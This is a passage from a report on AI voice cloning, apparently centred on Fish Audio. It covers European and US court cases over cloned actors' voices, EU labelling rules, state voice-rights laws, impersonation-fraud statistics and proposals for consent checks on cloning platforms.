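The third argument depends on what the actors signed. In *IA ALERTE VOL DE VOIX* (2023), the association LesVoix.fr circulated a contract clause that bans speech synthesis and requires the producer to take technical measures to enforce the ban. An actor whose contract includes this clause can show that nobody had permission to pass the recordings on for cloning.

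Courts have begun to decide similar cases, though against the people who publish cloned speech rather than the companies that supply the models. In August 2025 a German court ruled that an AI imitation had infringed a claimant's right to their own voice. CMS's *Lehmann v. YouTube* reports that the court treated the AI imitation like one by a human impersonator. Much of the audience believed the claimant took part in the videos, and the court gave this more weight than the defendant's freedom of expression.

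In France, an anonymous YouTuber used AI to make videos in the voice of the actor Denis Podalydès. A Paris court ordered Google, which owns YouTube, to identify the channel's creator, according to the OECD's *French Actor Denis Podalydès Sues Over AI-Generated Deepfake Voice on YouTube* (2026). Krug (2026), in *Denis Podalydès*, called the order a first court victory over the theft of the actor's voice by AI. Journal du Net's *Denis Podalydès porte plainte contre le créateur d'une chaîne YouTube* (2026) reported that Podalydès had filed a complaint against the creator by early August.

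The sources don't connect the Podalydès videos with Fish Audio. But the case suggests that an actor could also ask a judge to make a cloning platform reveal who uploaded a voice, although the platform may have little more than an email address.

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate synthetic audio to mark it in a form that software can detect. People who publish a deepfake, a realistic imitation of a real person, must generally disclose that it is artificial. In its February article, Fish Audio says the law classes certain voice-cloning applications as "high-risk", but the labelling duties apply whether or not an application is in that category.

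A clone of Julia Roberts's French voice could be correctly labelled and still be unauthorised, because labelling doesn't replace consent. Fish Audio's 2024 terms forbid users from presenting generated speech as entirely human but only encourage them to say it came from AI, which is weaker than the European rule.

Google is more cautious in Europe. Its Gemini 3.8 models can copy a voice from 30 seconds of audio, but not in the European Economic Area, Actu Alt Plus' *Clonage de voix chez Google* (2026) reports. People there can still design a new voice that isn't a real person's. In a written question published by the Assemblée nationale, a member of the French parliament has asked the government whether it will require prior, explicit and paid consent for any use of an artist's voice. Such a requirement would rule out the way Fish Audio's library is now filled, at least for artists' voices.

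### Voice rights in the United States

In the United States, legal protection for a person's voice depends largely on the state. Fish Audio's February article lists California, New York and Tennessee as states where people can control the commercial use of their voices. Tennessee's ELVIS Act covers AI imitations as well as recordings. A California law in force since January 2025 protects performers after their death. The NO FAKES Act, which would create a national right against unauthorised replicas, was still a proposal when the article appeared.

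People who sue over a cloned voice may not collect any money. Lovo filed for bankruptcy in May 2026, and the judge paused Lehrman and Sage's case shortly before a hearing. The company estimated its assets at $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). Fish Audio has far more money, so someone who won a claim against it would have a better chance of collecting.

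The Lovo case also differs because Lehrman and Sage accused the company itself of making the clones, whereas Fish Audio can say that a user chose and uploaded the voice. Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally protects websites from liability for what their users publish.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) about Speechify, the company behind the Simba voice models, attacks that defence. It argues that a company whose software turns a clip into a new voice creates content and doesn't merely host it. The same argument could apply to Fish Audio, because the user supplies five seconds of sound and the company's model produces everything the clone says. The draft presents the consumer advocates' case to the authorities, so it doesn't show how a court would rule.

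### Impersonation fraud

Cloned voices can also help criminals deceive people. In one familiar scam, a grandparent gets a call from someone who sounds like a grandchild, claims to be under arrest and asks for $5,000 for bail. The Consumer Federation of America had Speechify generate such a call, as well as messages purporting to come from a boss and a tax official. The federation also cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and reproduced a fake call that had told voters to skip the 2024 New Hampshire primary.

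The draft cites official figures for the scale of impersonation fraud in the United States:

| Source | What it counts | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | All impersonation scams, 2025 | $3.5 billion |
| FBI | Impersonation of government officials, 2023 | $394 million |
| FBI | Impersonation of government officials, 2025 | Almost $798 million |

Losses to impersonation scams have nearly tripled since 2020, and these scams made up one in three fraud reports to the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. Older victims of these and other scams filed more than 201,000 complaints with the FBI and lost over $38,000 each on average.

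None of these figures shows how much of the damage involved a cloned voice. Impersonation also includes false text messages about unpaid delivery fees and calls from people who merely claim to work for the tax office. Cheap cloning probably makes some of these crimes easier, but losses could also have risen for other reasons. The figures also leave out unreported crimes.

The draft doesn't attribute any fraud to Fish Audio. The company's terms prohibit fraudulent use, but such a rule mainly gives it grounds to close an account after the harm has happened. Closing accounts doesn't stop someone who runs S2 on their own computer.

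### Checking consent before a voice goes online

Osuke Honda, whose firm co-led the July funding round, told The Next Web that consent, transparency and attribution "must be built into the product rather than treated as afterthoughts". Fish Audio's professional clones meet that standard for consent when someone creates them, but its instant clones don't, because the first serious check comes when somebody complains.

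The company could require a live reading before anyone publishes a voice in the library, and it already has the software to do so. This rule would probably have kept out most of the clones the French actors found, since the uploaders would have needed the actors' help. The library would grow more slowly, and Fish Audio would have to decide what to do with the two million voices already in it.

An attacker could try to defeat the check with Fish Audio's own technology by making an instant clone of an actor, having it read the passage and playing the result into the microphone. Fish Audio says that only the real speaker can pass, but its description doesn't mention any test against synthetic speech. The Consumer Federation of America found a much simpler weakness at Speechify, which asked users to read a script but accepted a recording of something else.

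Fish Audio could also stop deleted voices from coming back by storing each successful claimant's voiceprint and comparing new uploads with it. The French actors wanted platforms to refuse unauthorised clones, not just remove them on request. But some people sound alike. If the software wrongly matched one voice in a thousand, comparing a single claimant with the existing library would flag about 2,000 voices that belong to other people. The company would also have to store biometric data about people who have little reason to trust it.

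Requiring a live reading for every clone, including private ones, would prevent more fraud on the company's website. It would also exclude some people with good reasons to clone a voice. Someone who can no longer speak because of illness may have old recordings but can't read a new sentence aloud. Fish Audio would need another way to verify these users, such as the identity documents and evidence it already requests from people who want a clone removed.
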